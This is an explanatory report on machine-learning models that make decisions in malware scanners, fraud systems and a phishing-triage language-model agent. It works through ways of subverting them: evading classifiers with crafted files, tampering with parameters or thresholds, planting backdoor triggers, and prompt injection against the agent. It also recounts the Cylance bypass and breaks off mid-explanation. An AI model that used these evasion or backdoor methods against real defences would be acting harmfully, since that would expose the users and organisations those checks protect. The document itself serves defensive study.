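# Machine-learning models as decision-makers in security and other products, and the attack surface they create

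## What a model decides inside a product, and why products rely on it

Many commercial products use a machine-learning model, a function with learned numerical parameters that turns an input into an output such as a score, a label or text. Antivirus software uses a model to classify files as malicious or safe. Payment companies use one to estimate whether a purchase is fraudulent, and banks use one to check that a selfie shows the same person as a passport photograph. The model only produces the output, and ordinary program code then acts on it, for example by quarantining the file or declining the card.

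When a product acts on a model's decisions, the model becomes part of the product's security. Someone who can steer, copy, alter or replace the model can change what the product does, often without breaking any other component. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it, and a model adds several: the inputs it reads, the data it was trained on, the file that stores it and the code that loads that file. What an attacker gains at these points depends on the model's decision authority, which is the extent to which its output determines the product's action without another check that could change that action.

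### One file through a scanner

An endpoint scanner is a security program that runs on a laptop or server and checks its files. When an employee downloads an installer, the scanner has to turn it into numbers before the installer runs, because a model can only calculate with numbers. According to BlackBerry's notice about a bypass of its CylancePROTECT scanner, a parser examines the file, extracts features (any aspect of the file that software can measure or interpret) and passes them to a mathematical algorithm.

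*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a research benchmark, provides a detailed public example of such features. It includes data on 3.2 million files and code that reduces each Windows program to 2,568 values. Some of these are crude, like the file's size and its first four bytes. Others come from counts of each byte value, searches for 76 text patterns, the headers Windows uses to load the program, and the program's code-signing certificates (how many there are, whether one is self-signed, how its date compares with the date of compilation). Another 88 record warnings from the parser, since malicious files packed or modified after compilation often fail to parse correctly. The scanner can collect all of this without running the program.

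The benchmark's model is a collection of decision trees that Joyce and colleagues built with LightGBM, a software library for the purpose. Training ran for 500 rounds, each of which added a tree with up to 64 end points. A tree asks yes-or-no questions about the feature values until it arrives at a number. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the scanner compares that score with a threshold. In symbols, the product acts when

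f(θ, φ(x)) ≥ τ

Here x is the raw input, in this case the installer, and φ is the feature extractor, so φ(x) is the list of 2,568 values. The parameters θ are the numbers learned in training. In a model made of trees, they are the cut-offs in the questions and the values at the end points. The function f combines the parameters and features into a score, and τ is the threshold at which the product acts.

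The vendor or the customer can choose τ instead of leaving it to training, and the choice trades missed malware against false alarms. The benchmark model caught 94.48% of the malicious test files at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. On a computer with 100,000 harmless files, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 1,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%, and reaching that rate with the same model means raising τ and missing more malware.

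A product can also have more than one threshold. CrowdStrike lets customers of its Falcon scanner set detection, which raises an alert, separately from prevention, which blocks the file. The options for each are disabled, cautious, moderate and aggressive. Detection has to be at least as strong as prevention, so the threshold for alerting cannot be higher than the threshold for blocking. A file that scores between the two raises an alert for a person to investigate, and a file that scores below both passes.

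Commercial scanners tend to chain several models. The engine described in Arctic Wolf's *Scoring files with Endpoint Defense AI* has separate models for Windows, macOS and Linux programs, for older and newer Office documents, for PDFs and for archives. Microsoft Defender Antivirus checks a file on the device first and, if the file is unknown, sends it or its metadata to the cloud. The formula applies at each stage, and conventional code joins the results. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and found that the vulnerabilities were often in this joining code. Models acted on the outputs of other models, so when one failed to stop an invalid input, the next received data outside the range it could handle.

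### Training, inference and what an attacker can see

The standard vocabulary comes from surveys such as *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). In training, a learning algorithm uses examples with known answers to adjust the model's parameters, θ, so that its predictions move closer to those answers. Developers then measure accuracy on separate test data. Once the product ships, θ stays fixed and the model computes outputs for new inputs. This step is called inference.

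Joyce and colleagues trained their model on 2.6 million files that first appeared over 52 weeks, and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. They took the known answers from antivirus products, labelling a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and harmless if none did in a repeat scan 30 or more days after it first appeared. Their model therefore learns to predict, on the day a file appears, the verdict that other scanners will reach later, which is useful but not quite the same as whether the file is actually malicious.

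A model's parameters can stay fixed for a long time. Arctic Wolf lists its model files by name, and if the digits in the names are dates, the model for Linux programs is about five years older than the one for Windows programs. Other systems learn continually, such as those of the payment company Stripe, which feeds merchants' fraud reports back into its models.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows something about its internals, such as the algorithm, the parameters or the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this information and works from inputs and outputs. A black-box attacker can learn much more from a system that returns a numerical score, which shows whether a change to the input helped, than from one that returns only "good" or "bad".

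Where a model runs largely determines which kinds of attack are possible. Papernot and colleagues point out that companies compress models and ship them to smartphones, where attackers may recover the internals by reverse engineering. A scanner that keeps its models on the customer's machine is exposed in the same way, since an attacker can be a customer. A payment model on the processor's own servers is harder to access, though anyone with a card can still observe whether a purchase goes through.

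### Why learned models displaced hand-written rules

Analysts wrote malware rules by hand long before they trained models, and they still do. Anderson's 2017 conference talk, *Bot vs. Bot*, compared the two approaches. His hand-written rule called a file malware if it was smaller than 203 kilobytes and contained a particular Windows registry path more than three times. On a chart of file size against the number of times the path appears, this rule marks out a rectangle. Malware inside the rectangle would fall outside it if padded to 204 kilobytes, and the rule would miss it.

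A model trained on those two measurements can learn whatever boundary best separates the malicious examples from the harmless ones. A model can do the same with 2,568 measurements, which are too many for any analyst to write the conditions by hand. Anderson gave three reasons for preferring a learned model: the process is automatic, the model captures complex relationships between features, and it generalises to files it wasn't trained on.

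Automation matters because of the volume of new malware. The testing institute AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, according to its *Malware* page. The page already gave that figure in 2022, so it is better treated as a rough size than a current count. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports about half a million malicious files a day in 2025, by the security company's own count. At one minute per file, an analyst would need 7,500 hours to review AV-TEST's daily intake, equivalent to an eight-hour day for more than 900 people.

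Vendors' main argument for using models is that they generalise. Elastic's *Machine learning for cybersecurity only as effective as your implementation* argues that learned patterns carry over to new strains and are less brittle than hand-written rules, partly because the output is a graded score without a sharp cutoff. An older example, Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018), concerns a family of malware that spread by email. It reports that a new Emotet campaign tried to attack over a thousand potential victims within half an hour, and that models on the device and in the cloud blocked it for all of them. Both companies sell the products in question, and one success doesn't show how often the models fail.

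On the benchmark's later test files, the model scored a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. Those files included many new versions of familiar malware, which suggests that the model copes with variants. Joyce and colleagues then tested it on two harder groups. The first contained 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. The second contained 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed when the files first appeared.

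For these they report the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when more false alarms are mixed in with the real malware. It was 0.997 on the main test, 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the files that the antivirus products had missed. Some of that fall reflects how common malware was in each test. Half the files in the main test were malicious, against fewer than one in a hundred in the test on new families, and rarer malware lowers the score even if the model is no worse. But malware was about twice as common in the last test as in the one on new families, and the score was still far lower, so the files that the antivirus products had missed are harder to detect. The model was an untuned baseline, and a commercial one may do better. Still, the claim that learned models recognise unfamiliar things holds best when those things resemble their training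 data.

The products still use rules as well as models. The antivirus engines behind those labels combine file signatures, hand-made heuristics and machine learning, and BlackBerry lists memory defence, script control and device control alongside its model.

### Where models hold authority now

Malware scanners give models wide authority, partly because models can decide faster than a person could review the decision. Microsoft says that when its antivirus detects suspicious behaviour, cloud classifiers return a verdict within milliseconds and the software on the device blocks the threat. Microsoft also says that Defender's models and other automatic methods block most new threats the first time they encounter them, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

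Payment systems have to assess fraud risk during the purchase. Stripe's fraud system, Radar, uses hundreds of risk factors to score each payment from 0 to 99. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives default thresholds of 65 for elevated risk and 75 for high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, though merchants on some plans can send the latter to a person for review. In Stripe's examples, a payment scoring 23 is allowed, one scoring 68 is sent for review, and one scoring 92 is blocked before it reaches the card network. A merchant who thinks a block was wrong can put the payer on an allow list, but this helps only with the next attempt. In Stripe's example of a failed risk evaluation, the payment goes through.

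Stripe is now letting models help set the threshold, τ in the formula, as well. Under the newer scheme in Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the merchant picks a preference such as "Maximize revenue" and Radar sets the blocking thresholds, with separate models for different kinds of fraud. An optional control temporarily tightens the thresholds when Radar detects a wave of fraud against the merchant. The merchant's custom rules still apply, so a business that writes one keeps some control over the outcome.

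Adyen, another payment company, gives its model much the same power. According to Adyen's *How do I adjust my fraud risk blocking threshold?*, the model sorts payments into five risk levels, and the system blocks those above the merchant's threshold before authorisation. Merchants can change that threshold, but not the one on Adyen's separate model for bot attacks.

Driver assistance, identity checks and content moderation use the same sequence of steps. In one of Papernot and colleagues' examples, a car's camera captures the road, the model turns the pixels into the label "stop sign", and the car stops. The label largely determines what the car does because there is no time to check it before braking, although the driver or another sensor may overrule it. Identity checks allow more time, so a company opening an account online can pass a doubtful face match to its staff. In content moderation,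 platforms remove some posts on the model's score alone and queue others for a moderator.

Language models are newer to security work. Companies encourage employees to report suspicious emails, and most of what employees report is harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a sample of live reports in which only about 12% were malicious. In March 2025, Microsoft introduced an agent that sorts such reports, and it has since made the agent generally available. According to Microsoft, the agent uses a large language model to assess the email, and it can also open links and attachments in a safe environment and consult threat intelligence. Attackers write much of the text the agent reads, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in an email so that the model follows it as an instruction.

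When the agent classifies a report as a false alarm, it closes the alert without human review. When it classifies the email as malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Analysts can reclassify a closed alert, but they have to look for it first. Microsoft has extended the agent, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts, including signs of password spraying (trying common passwords against many accounts). The agent has only a few permissions. It can read security data and email, and it can manage alerts, which includes its most consequential power, closing them.

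Most figures on how well this works come from the seller. A trade-press article, Petri's *Microsoft Security Copilot Expands with Phishing Triage Agent for Faster Incident Response*, reports that the agent automatically resolves 90% of false positives. Microsoft (2026) reports that the agent saves analysts at one hospital network, St. Luke's, more than 200 hours a month. It also cites "independent" randomised studies in which analysts using the agent gave 77% more accurate verdicts.

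That last number matches the headline result of the trial by Bono, who works at Microsoft. The 77% is a gain in F1 score, which combines the share of flagged emails that were malicious with the share of malicious emails that analysts flagged. It comes from a favourable case, a set of 93 emails on which the agent made no mistakes. Bono also calculated the result for an agent with 80% precision and recall, which he says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The gain then dropped to 48%, and analysts with the agent caught a share of malicious emails that was not significantly different from the share caught by analysts without it.

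### Advising and acting

The same model can be used to raise alerts at one company and to block files at another. Elastic's *Configure an Endpoint Security integration policy*, written for version 8.2, describes malware protection that a customer can set to "Detect" or "Prevent". In Detect mode, the model's verdict produces an alert and the file stays where it is, while in Prevent mode, the default, the software blocks the file. The features, parameters and score can be identical in both modes, with the only difference being the code that runs after the software compares the score with τ.

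An adviser's mistake does harm only if the person accepts it, and Bono's trial measured how often people do. He randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and gave each analyst a queue of 25 reported emails. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and the third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent existed. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted one in each queue. He switched the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a plausible justification like those the agent gives for harmless emails.

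Analysts who saw the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged the same kind of email without the agent. But analysts shown a harmless email with a "malicious" verdict got it wrong about as often as those who saw no verdict. Bono had told the analysts using the agent that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, so they had reason to trust them.

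Bono concludes that companies should let the agent close the alerts it clears, as the product already does. Reviewers mostly agree with it anyway, and keeping those emails out of the queue accounted for 83% of the productivity gain. That seems reasonable if the agent makes few ordinary errors, but it looks worse if an attacker is deliberately trying to get a malicious email cleared. Analysts working alone caught 83% of the planted emails, while analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught 54%. If the agent closes the alert itself, analysts catch none of them unless someone reopens the case. The two detection rates rest on only 108 judgements, one planted email per analyst. The agent had also classified all of those emails correctly before Bono changed the verdict, and emails that actually fool the agent may fool more people too.

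## How control of a model becomes control of a product's decisions

Where an attacker interferes with a model determines who else is affected and whether anyone notices. The differences are easiest to see in a scanner small enough to calculate by hand. The one below is invented and its numbers are illustrative. It measures three features of each file and combines them as

z = 2·(packed) + 1·(suspicious calls) − 0.5·(familiar benign strings) − 1

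"Packed" is 1 if the program is compressed or encrypted so that its real code appears only when it runs, and 0 otherwise. "Suspicious calls" is the number of calls to operating-system functions that malware often uses. "Familiar benign strings" is the number of text strings common in harmless software. The scanner turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and blocks any file that scores at least 0.9, which corresponds to a z of about 2.2.

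Suppose a malicious file is packed, makes three suspicious calls and contains no familiar strings. Its z is 2 + 3 − 0 − 1 = 4, its score is 0.982, and the scanner blocks it. An attacker could get the same program released in any of four ways.

| Change | z | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.982 | 0.9 | Blocked |
| Add six familiar benign strings to the file | 1 | 0.731 | 0.9 | Released |
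| Change the model's constant from −1 to −3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.9 | Released |
| Put a weight of −10 on a rare trigger feature, and give the file that feature | −6 | 0.002 | 0.9 | Released |
| Raise the threshold | 4 | 0.982 | 0.99 | Released |

### Access, side effects and traces

**Adding strings** requires access only to the attacker's own file. Six strings are more than enough, since four lower the score to 0.881, but the attacker has to find out how many are needed. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes eleven kinds of access to a machine-learning system, two of which matter here. An attacker who can see scores knows the idea is working after one string, when the score falls from 0.982 to 0.971, while an attacker who sees only decisions is blocked three times before the fourth string succeeds.

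This change doesn't affect any other file's score, and a defender who compares the installed model with the vendor's original finds no difference. The log records one more file with a passing score. It may also record a series of nearly identical files that the scanner blocked shortly before, unless the attacker practised on a private copy of the product.

Changing the constant requires write access to the model's parameters. A change on one laptop affects only that laptop, but a change in the vendor's model repository affects every customer who installs the next update. Bitton and colleagues similarly point out that tampering with training data can influence decisions far beyond the computer that stores it. If a model keeps learning after release, an attacker may not need write access. Papernot and colleagues describe how Kloft and others attacked an anomaly detector that regularly retrained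 itself on recent data. The data points they inserted gradually moved the boundary between normal and malicious.

The new constant lowers z by 2 for every file. Among files without familiar strings, the scanner used to block packed programs that made two or more suspicious calls, but it now blocks them only if they make at least four. Harmless files score lower too, so users see fewer false alarms and have no reason to complain. Each log entry looks normal by itself, because a score of 0.881 is below the 0.9 threshold. The defender could notice that all scores have dropped, that the scanner now misses known malware in a routine test, or that the model file has changed.

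**Planting a trigger** requires control of the parameters or the training process, and later control of the file. The trigger must be a feature the scanner already measures, unless the attacker also alters the feature extractor. For a file without the trigger, the new term is −10 × 0, so the score doesn't change. Ordinary test results therefore stay the same unless a test file happens to contain the trigger.

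Papernot and colleagues explain why accuracy tests miss this. Test accuracy estimates the average error on data like the training data, so a model can be 100% accurate and still be wrong about inputs that almost never occur. Here the attacker chooses and supplies one of those inputs. The scanner logs the malicious file as harmless, with some of the highest confidence it has given any file. Comparing the model with the vendor's original would reveal the extra weight if the attacker added it after release, but not if it came from the vendor's own training, because the original would contain it too. A −10 is easy to spot in a model with five numbers, but real models are far larger, and researchers have hidden backdoors in them.

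**Raising the threshold** requires an administrator's account or other access to the settings, but no knowledge of machine learning. It doesn't change the model, so a check of the model file still passes. It affects other files in almost the same way as changing the constant. Only files with an original z of 4.5 are treated differently, because the higher threshold releases them and the lower constant doesn't. Unlike changing the constant, raising the threshold leaves a log entry showing that the scanner allowed a file with a score of 0.982, and the product may also record who changed the setting. Bitton and colleagues list fifteen assets that a machine-learning system should protect, from the store of raw data to performance monitoring, but they don't list the threshold separately.

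### The attack surface as a pipeline

Papernot and colleagues describe the attack surface as a sequence of stages in which a system collects an input, processes it into features, computes an output with the model, and passes that output to something that acts on it. Attackers can manipulate data collection and processing, corrupt the model, or tamper with its output. In the invented scanner, an attacker can add strings to the input, change the constant in the model, or raise the threshold at which the product acts on the output. To use the trigger, the attacker must alter the model first and the input later.

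An attacker can also exploit the processing stage. Suppose the attacker damages the file's structure so that the file still runs but the parser can't find the suspicious calls and reports none. Then z is 2 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 1, and the scanner releases the file with a score of 0.731, the same score as with six added strings. Papernot and colleagues note that models may perform badly when features are missing or corrupted, and that attackers can therefore subvert a system by denying it features.

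Their account treats training as another part of the surface. An attacker who can only read the training data can build a substitute model and try out inputs on it in private. One with write access can inject new examples or modify existing ones, and one who can change the learning algorithm itself controls the model. They cite a theoretical limit on tampering. To reach an error of at most ε, any learning algorithm needs the tampered share of the training data, β, to satisfy

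β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit is about 9%. But the limit concerns average error, which a trigger barely changes, so staying under the limit does not rule out a backdoor.

Attackers' goals fall into the security field's usual categories. Copying the model or exposing its training data violates confidentiality, making it produce the attacker's chosen output violates integrity, and making it unreliable or unusable violates availability. All four changes to the scanner are attacks on integrity. A breach of confidentiality can make one of them much easier, because an attacker with a copy of the model can work out how many strings to add without sending any files to the real scanner.

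Much of this scheme is still in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, also classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, Chen and Babar (2022) say the earlier survey attracted a great deal of research, but they call its scope outdated because it is limited to algorithms and their training data.

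The pipeline includes the action at the end, but researchers have mostly studied attacks on data and models. Someone who raises a threshold is attacking the system around the model. Of the 52 papers on security threats in Chen and Babar's review, only 7 concern that system, while 30 concern models and 15 concern data.

### When other checks can still block the file

Evtimov and colleagues start from the system around a model and treat the model as an insecure component. As security engineers do with any software, they ask who would attack it, with what abilities, and how much work the attack would take (the work factor). Even with full knowledge of the code and the model's parameters, they seldom succeeded on the first attempt when they tested deployed products. They suggest that a system should stop accepting inputs after several bad ones, which would hinder someone adding strings one at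 a time, but not someone practising on a private copy.

The effort an attack takes also depends on how much of the input the attacker controls. Evtimov and colleagues point out that replacing the pixels sent to a cloud vision service is trivial, while fooling a camera with a physical object takes skill or equipment. File scanners, like the cloud service, are easier to attack than the camera because the attacker writes the whole file.

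Whether a fooled model leads to a wrong decision depends on how the product combines its verdict with other checks. Suppose that the model misses 2% of malicious files, that a set of hand-written rules misses 20%, and that the two miss files independently of each other. If either can block a file, malware has to get past both:

0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4%

If an attacker makes the model call everything benign, the rules still work and 20% passes.

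Now suppose that a "benign" verdict from the model overrides the rules, which a vendor might choose to reduce the rules' false alarms. Every malicious file the model misses then passes, so 2% pass in normal use and 100% pass once an attacker controls the model. The rules may still raise alarms, but they no longer stop anything. In both arrangements, subverting the model lets through 50 times as much malware. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the number that pass rises from 4 to 200 if either check can block, and from 20 to 1,000 if the model can override the rules.

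The 0.4% figure is correct only if the model and the rules fail independently, so that the rules miss the same share of the files that fooled the model as of files in general. If the rules miss 80% of the files that fooled the model, 1.6% gets through. If they miss all of them, 2% gets through and the rules add nothing.

Such overlap is likely. Packing hides a program's code from rules and models alike, and the EMBER2024 model did worst on the files that antivirus products had missed. A second model may not catch what the first misses either, since Papernot and colleagues report that inputs made to fool one model often fool another. Chen and Babar cite a study of Android apps that use TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones. More than 87% of the apps were structurally similar, and an attack succeeded against all ten that the researchers chose as representative.

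Evtimov and colleagues recommend using several models that check one another to increase the effort an attack takes. They leave open whether an attacker can craft one input that fools both a model and the model that screens its inputs, and whether using more models together makes attacks harder.

The 20% figure may not hold in real attacks, because attackers don't pick files at random. The rules give the same result for a given file every time, so an attacker who can test files against them will use one they miss. An administrator's account that can raise the model's threshold may well be able to switch off the rules too.

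### Sending doubtful files to a person

A common safeguard is to let the model decide clear cases and send uncertain ones to a human. Suppose the invented scanner blocks files that score 0.9 or above, releases those below 0.5 and sends the rest to an analyst. The analyst would then receive the file with six added strings, which scores 0.731, and the file released by changing the constant to −3, which scores 0.881.

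But the attacker can lower the score further, until it falls below the review range. With nine strings, z is −0.5 and the score is 0.378, so no analyst sees the file. A constant of −6 gives a score of 0.269, and the trigger's score of 0.002 was already below the range. Someone who can edit the blocking threshold can probably also edit the limits of the review range.

The safeguard depends on the model's mistakes getting middling scores. This is often a reasonable assumption for ordinary errors, but an attacker who controls the score also controls how certain the model appears. Confidence is a poor guide on unfamiliar inputs even when an attacker makes little effort. Papernot and colleagues note that a classifier always outputs some class, and that researchers have found random noise that models classify with confidence. Attackers can also overwhelm the analysts by submitting thousands of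 harmless files that score between 0.5 and 0.9.

A sign of attack that doesn't depend on the score's size would be more useful. Evtimov and colleagues found that a physical object designed to fool a model often worked in some frames of a video and failed in others, so they suggest treating inconsistent predictions as a possible warning. A file scanner that examines a file once can't use this check because it has no series of predictions to compare.

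### Forcing false alarms

Some attackers want the product to block something legitimate. A company might want a rival's software quarantined, or an extortionist might threaten to have a shop's customers declined. A harmless installer that is packed, makes one suspicious call and contains two familiar strings has a z of 1 and a score of 0.731, so the invented scanner allows it. Raising the constant from −1 to 1 raises the score to 0.953 and blocks the installer, along with many other harmless files. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would also block it. A weight of +10 on a feature found only in one company's software, such as its signing certificate, would block that company's programs without affecting anyone else's.

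Changing the input is harder here, since attackers usually can't edit someone else's installer. It's easier when the input comes from a shared place, such as a road. Evtimov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nassi and others made a vehicle stop or veer out of its lane by projecting false images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markers onto and around the road. Papernot and colleagues observe that forcing one autonomous car to stop on a highway could halt all the traffic.

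Attackers can also influence a product's decisions when it learns from data they supply. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Perdisci and others on Polygraph, a tool that used samples of worm traffic to generate signatures for recognising computer worms. Adding noise to the traffic made Polygraph build signatures from fragments that had nothing to do with how the worm worked. The noise also shifted the threshold for using a signature to flag worms, so attackers could affect it without access to any settings. Stripe's option to tighten blocking during a wave of fraud may have a related weakness, since in principle someone could send a merchant a burst of obviously fraudulent payments to get its real customers declined.

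The term "false positive" can be misleading because the error's effect depends on the product. In a malware scanner, a false positive blocks a harmless file. In face recognition, a false positive is a match with the wrong person, which can let an impostor into an account, while a false negative can lock out the real customer.

Blocking a file when either the model or the rules flag it limits missed malware, but it lets an attacker who makes the model classify everything as malicious block every legitimate file. If the product blocks only when both flag a file, and the rules wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, the attacker can block only that 1%. But this product misses 21.6% of malware in normal use (1 − 0.98 × 0.80), and all of it if the attacker makes the model classify everything as benign. When a product can only block or release a file, no combination of model and rules in which the model's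 output can affect the decision limits both kinds of damage.

False alarms can also help an attacker get malware past a scanner. If the scanner keeps blocking programs that employees need, the company may itself raise the threshold for blocking.

### What MITRE's catalogue records

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It draws on real-world attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* opens with one of these permitted exercises, though it calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems". In 2020, Microsoft's red team targeted an internal model that decided whether to grant requests for cloud resources. Without touching the code, the team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found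 inputs that the copy misjudged, and used them to get the real model to approve requests it should have denied.

ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage), 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. The data file that MITRE (2026) released in May has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* lists 178 techniques, 68 case studies and 37 mitigations. Its 178 includes sub-techniques, which Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* counts separately (101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques). The comparable total for September 2025 is 112, so techniques and sub-techniques together grew by about 59% in roughly a year, while the number of case studies doubled.

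Some of that growth reflects the effort put into cataloguing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase that helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also expanded coverage of language models and of agents, which are AI systems that take actions with little supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) summarises an investigation that examined incidents involving the agent OpenClaw and looked for the techniques that attackers most depend on.

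The strength of the evidence varies between ATLAS entries. ATLAS now gives each technique a maturity level, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The catalogue is therefore useful for learning what attackers could try, but not for estimating how often they try it.

Of the changes to the invented scanner, adding strings fits the catalogue's "Evade AI Model", and altering the constant or planting a trigger fits "Manipulate AI Model" or "Poison Training Data", depending on the method. Raising the threshold looks more like ordinary tampering with security software, which belongs in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) covers an April release that split the "Defense Evasion" category in two. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026)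 explains that "Stealth" covers attackers who hide while the security tools keep running, and "Defense Impairment" covers attackers who disrupt the tools themselves, so disguising a file is stealth and raising the threshold is impairment. Altering the constant has features of both, because the attacker has changed the scanner, but it keeps running and reports nothing wrong.

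## Crafted inputs that a classifier misjudges

Adding four strings got a malicious file past the invented scanner, and anyone who can read the scanner's formula can see why. Vendors don't publish their formulas, so an attacker finds out which features lower the score, adds them to the malicious input without breaking it, and tests the result. If the product still blocks the input, the attacker tries again.

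How hard the first step is depends on what the attacker can see. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, sort attacks on security models into three groups. An attacker who has the parameters of a neural network can calculate which changes help most. Anderson and colleagues write the changed input as

x* = x + σ(∇ₓJ(x; θ))

where ∇ₓJ, the gradient, has one number per feature for how strongly a small change in that feature moves the score in the attacker's favour. The function σ converts the calculated change into one the input can actually undergo. For the invented scanner, the gradient of z is just its three weights, 2, 1 and −0.5. The attacker can unpack the program, remove suspicious calls or add strings, and adding strings takes the least work.

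Attackers in the other two groups see only scores or only verdicts. Those who see only verdicts can still use them to train a substitute model and calculate gradients on it.

### The claim about gradient descent

In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, issued one (VU#425163) about neural networks trained by gradient descent, rather than about a specific product. According to the note, anyone who can influence what such a network classifies can force it to make mistakes of their choosing.

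Training is a search for the parameters θ that make the expected loss, E[L(f(θ, x), y)], as small as possible, where L measures how far the network's output is from the correct label y. Finding the best θ is often computationally out of reach. Developers therefore use stochastic gradient descent, which takes a few examples at a time and nudges θ in the direction that reduces the loss on them, until they have parameters θ̂ that are good enough. The claim is that for a network fitted this way, someone can find an input x′ such that

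|x − x′| < ε, while f(θ̂, x) = y and f(θ̂, x′) = y′

Here ε is an arbitrary small distance and y′ is whatever other label the attacker wants.

This can't be literally true of every input, because a network's score changes continuously with its input. A file that scores well above the threshold keeps its label if the change is small enough. A safer claim is that the change needed is often much smaller than people would expect. The note's examples fit that claim: eyeglass frames that make face recognition report someone else, and audio clips that a speech recogniser transcribes as a sentence of the attacker's choosing. The CERT Coordination Center also concedes that it isn't always clear how much access an attacker needs. In the cases it knew of, the computing time ranged from seconds to weeks.

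The claim doesn't cover every malware detector. The EMBER2024 model is a set of decision trees, which LightGBM builds by a different method, so experiments are needed to show whether attackers can evade it. Malware authors also have little reason to keep ε small. People might notice an altered photograph, but they don't read a program's bytes before running it, so an attacker can add megabytes as long as the program still works.

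### Keeping the file working

*Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, by the security company Endgame, explains how altering a program differs from altering an image. Both are sequences of numbers, but an image with a few altered pixels is still an image, while a program with one altered byte may not load, or may load and no longer do anything harmful. In the formula above, σ does little more for an image than keep the pixel values within range, but it accounts for most of the difficulty with a program.

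Attackers therefore look for places where the Windows program format tolerates extra content. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) lists several: headers kept for compatibility with DOS, unused space between the program's sections, new sections, and the space after the last section. An attacker can also rename sections, or add an entry to the import table (the list of system functions the program uses) for a function the program never calls.

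Adding imports to a malicious program is less likely to break it than removing them, because the program doesn't have to use the new ones. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes an attack that can only add imports. It picks the category of harmless software that the malicious program already resembles most and adds imports to strengthen the resemblance. Adding twenty imports cut the share of malware that the detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. However, the detector judged programs only by their imports, so the attack didn't have to disguise anything else.

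Even careful changes can break a program. *Tarallo* (2025) altered the sequence of system calls that malware makes as it runs, then ran each original and modified program five times in a sandbox, an isolated machine for observing software. The behaviour matched in 89% of cases. Some of the other 11% may be programs that behave differently from run to run, but an evasion rate reported without such a check is still less reliable.

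Many older results did not include a file that was shown to work. Anderson and colleagues point out that MalGAN, a 2017 attack reported as 100% effective, altered only lists of features and never produced a file. They contrast it with work by Xu and others, who searched for variants of malicious PDFs that would evade detection, ran each variant in a sandbox and compared its behaviour with the original's. After about a week, the search had turned 500 malicious PDFs into nearly 17,000 variants that the classifier PDFrate missed, including at least one for every original.

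### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian company, evaded the commercial product CylancePROTECT without calculating any gradients. Their own report, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), is the fullest account. CylancePROTECT scores files from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless, so its scale runs in the opposite direction from the invented scanner's.

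They first turned on detailed logging, which made the product write its scores to a file. Their test sample was Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, with one byte changed so that it no longer matched any list of known files. The product gave it a score of −852, so up to this point it was working as advertised.

Next they reverse-engineered the software, with help from patent filings and public talks. One of the product's library files contained the model in encrypted form. They expected to spend days or weeks decrypting and studying it, but then noticed that the product's code included a function that took the model and a file and returned a score. They wrote a small program that called this function, and it returned a score of −0.852764 for their Mimikatz. They could then score any file in private, as often as they liked.

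They could also watch the scoring happen. The parser measured a file's properties, and the product compared each one with values stored in the model. It checked the compilation date, for example, against 3,523 ranges of dates. Each match raised or lowered some of the entries in a list of 7,000 feature values, v, and three matrices then reduced that list to 256 numbers, to another 256, and finally to one:

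score = g(C · g(B · g(A · v)))

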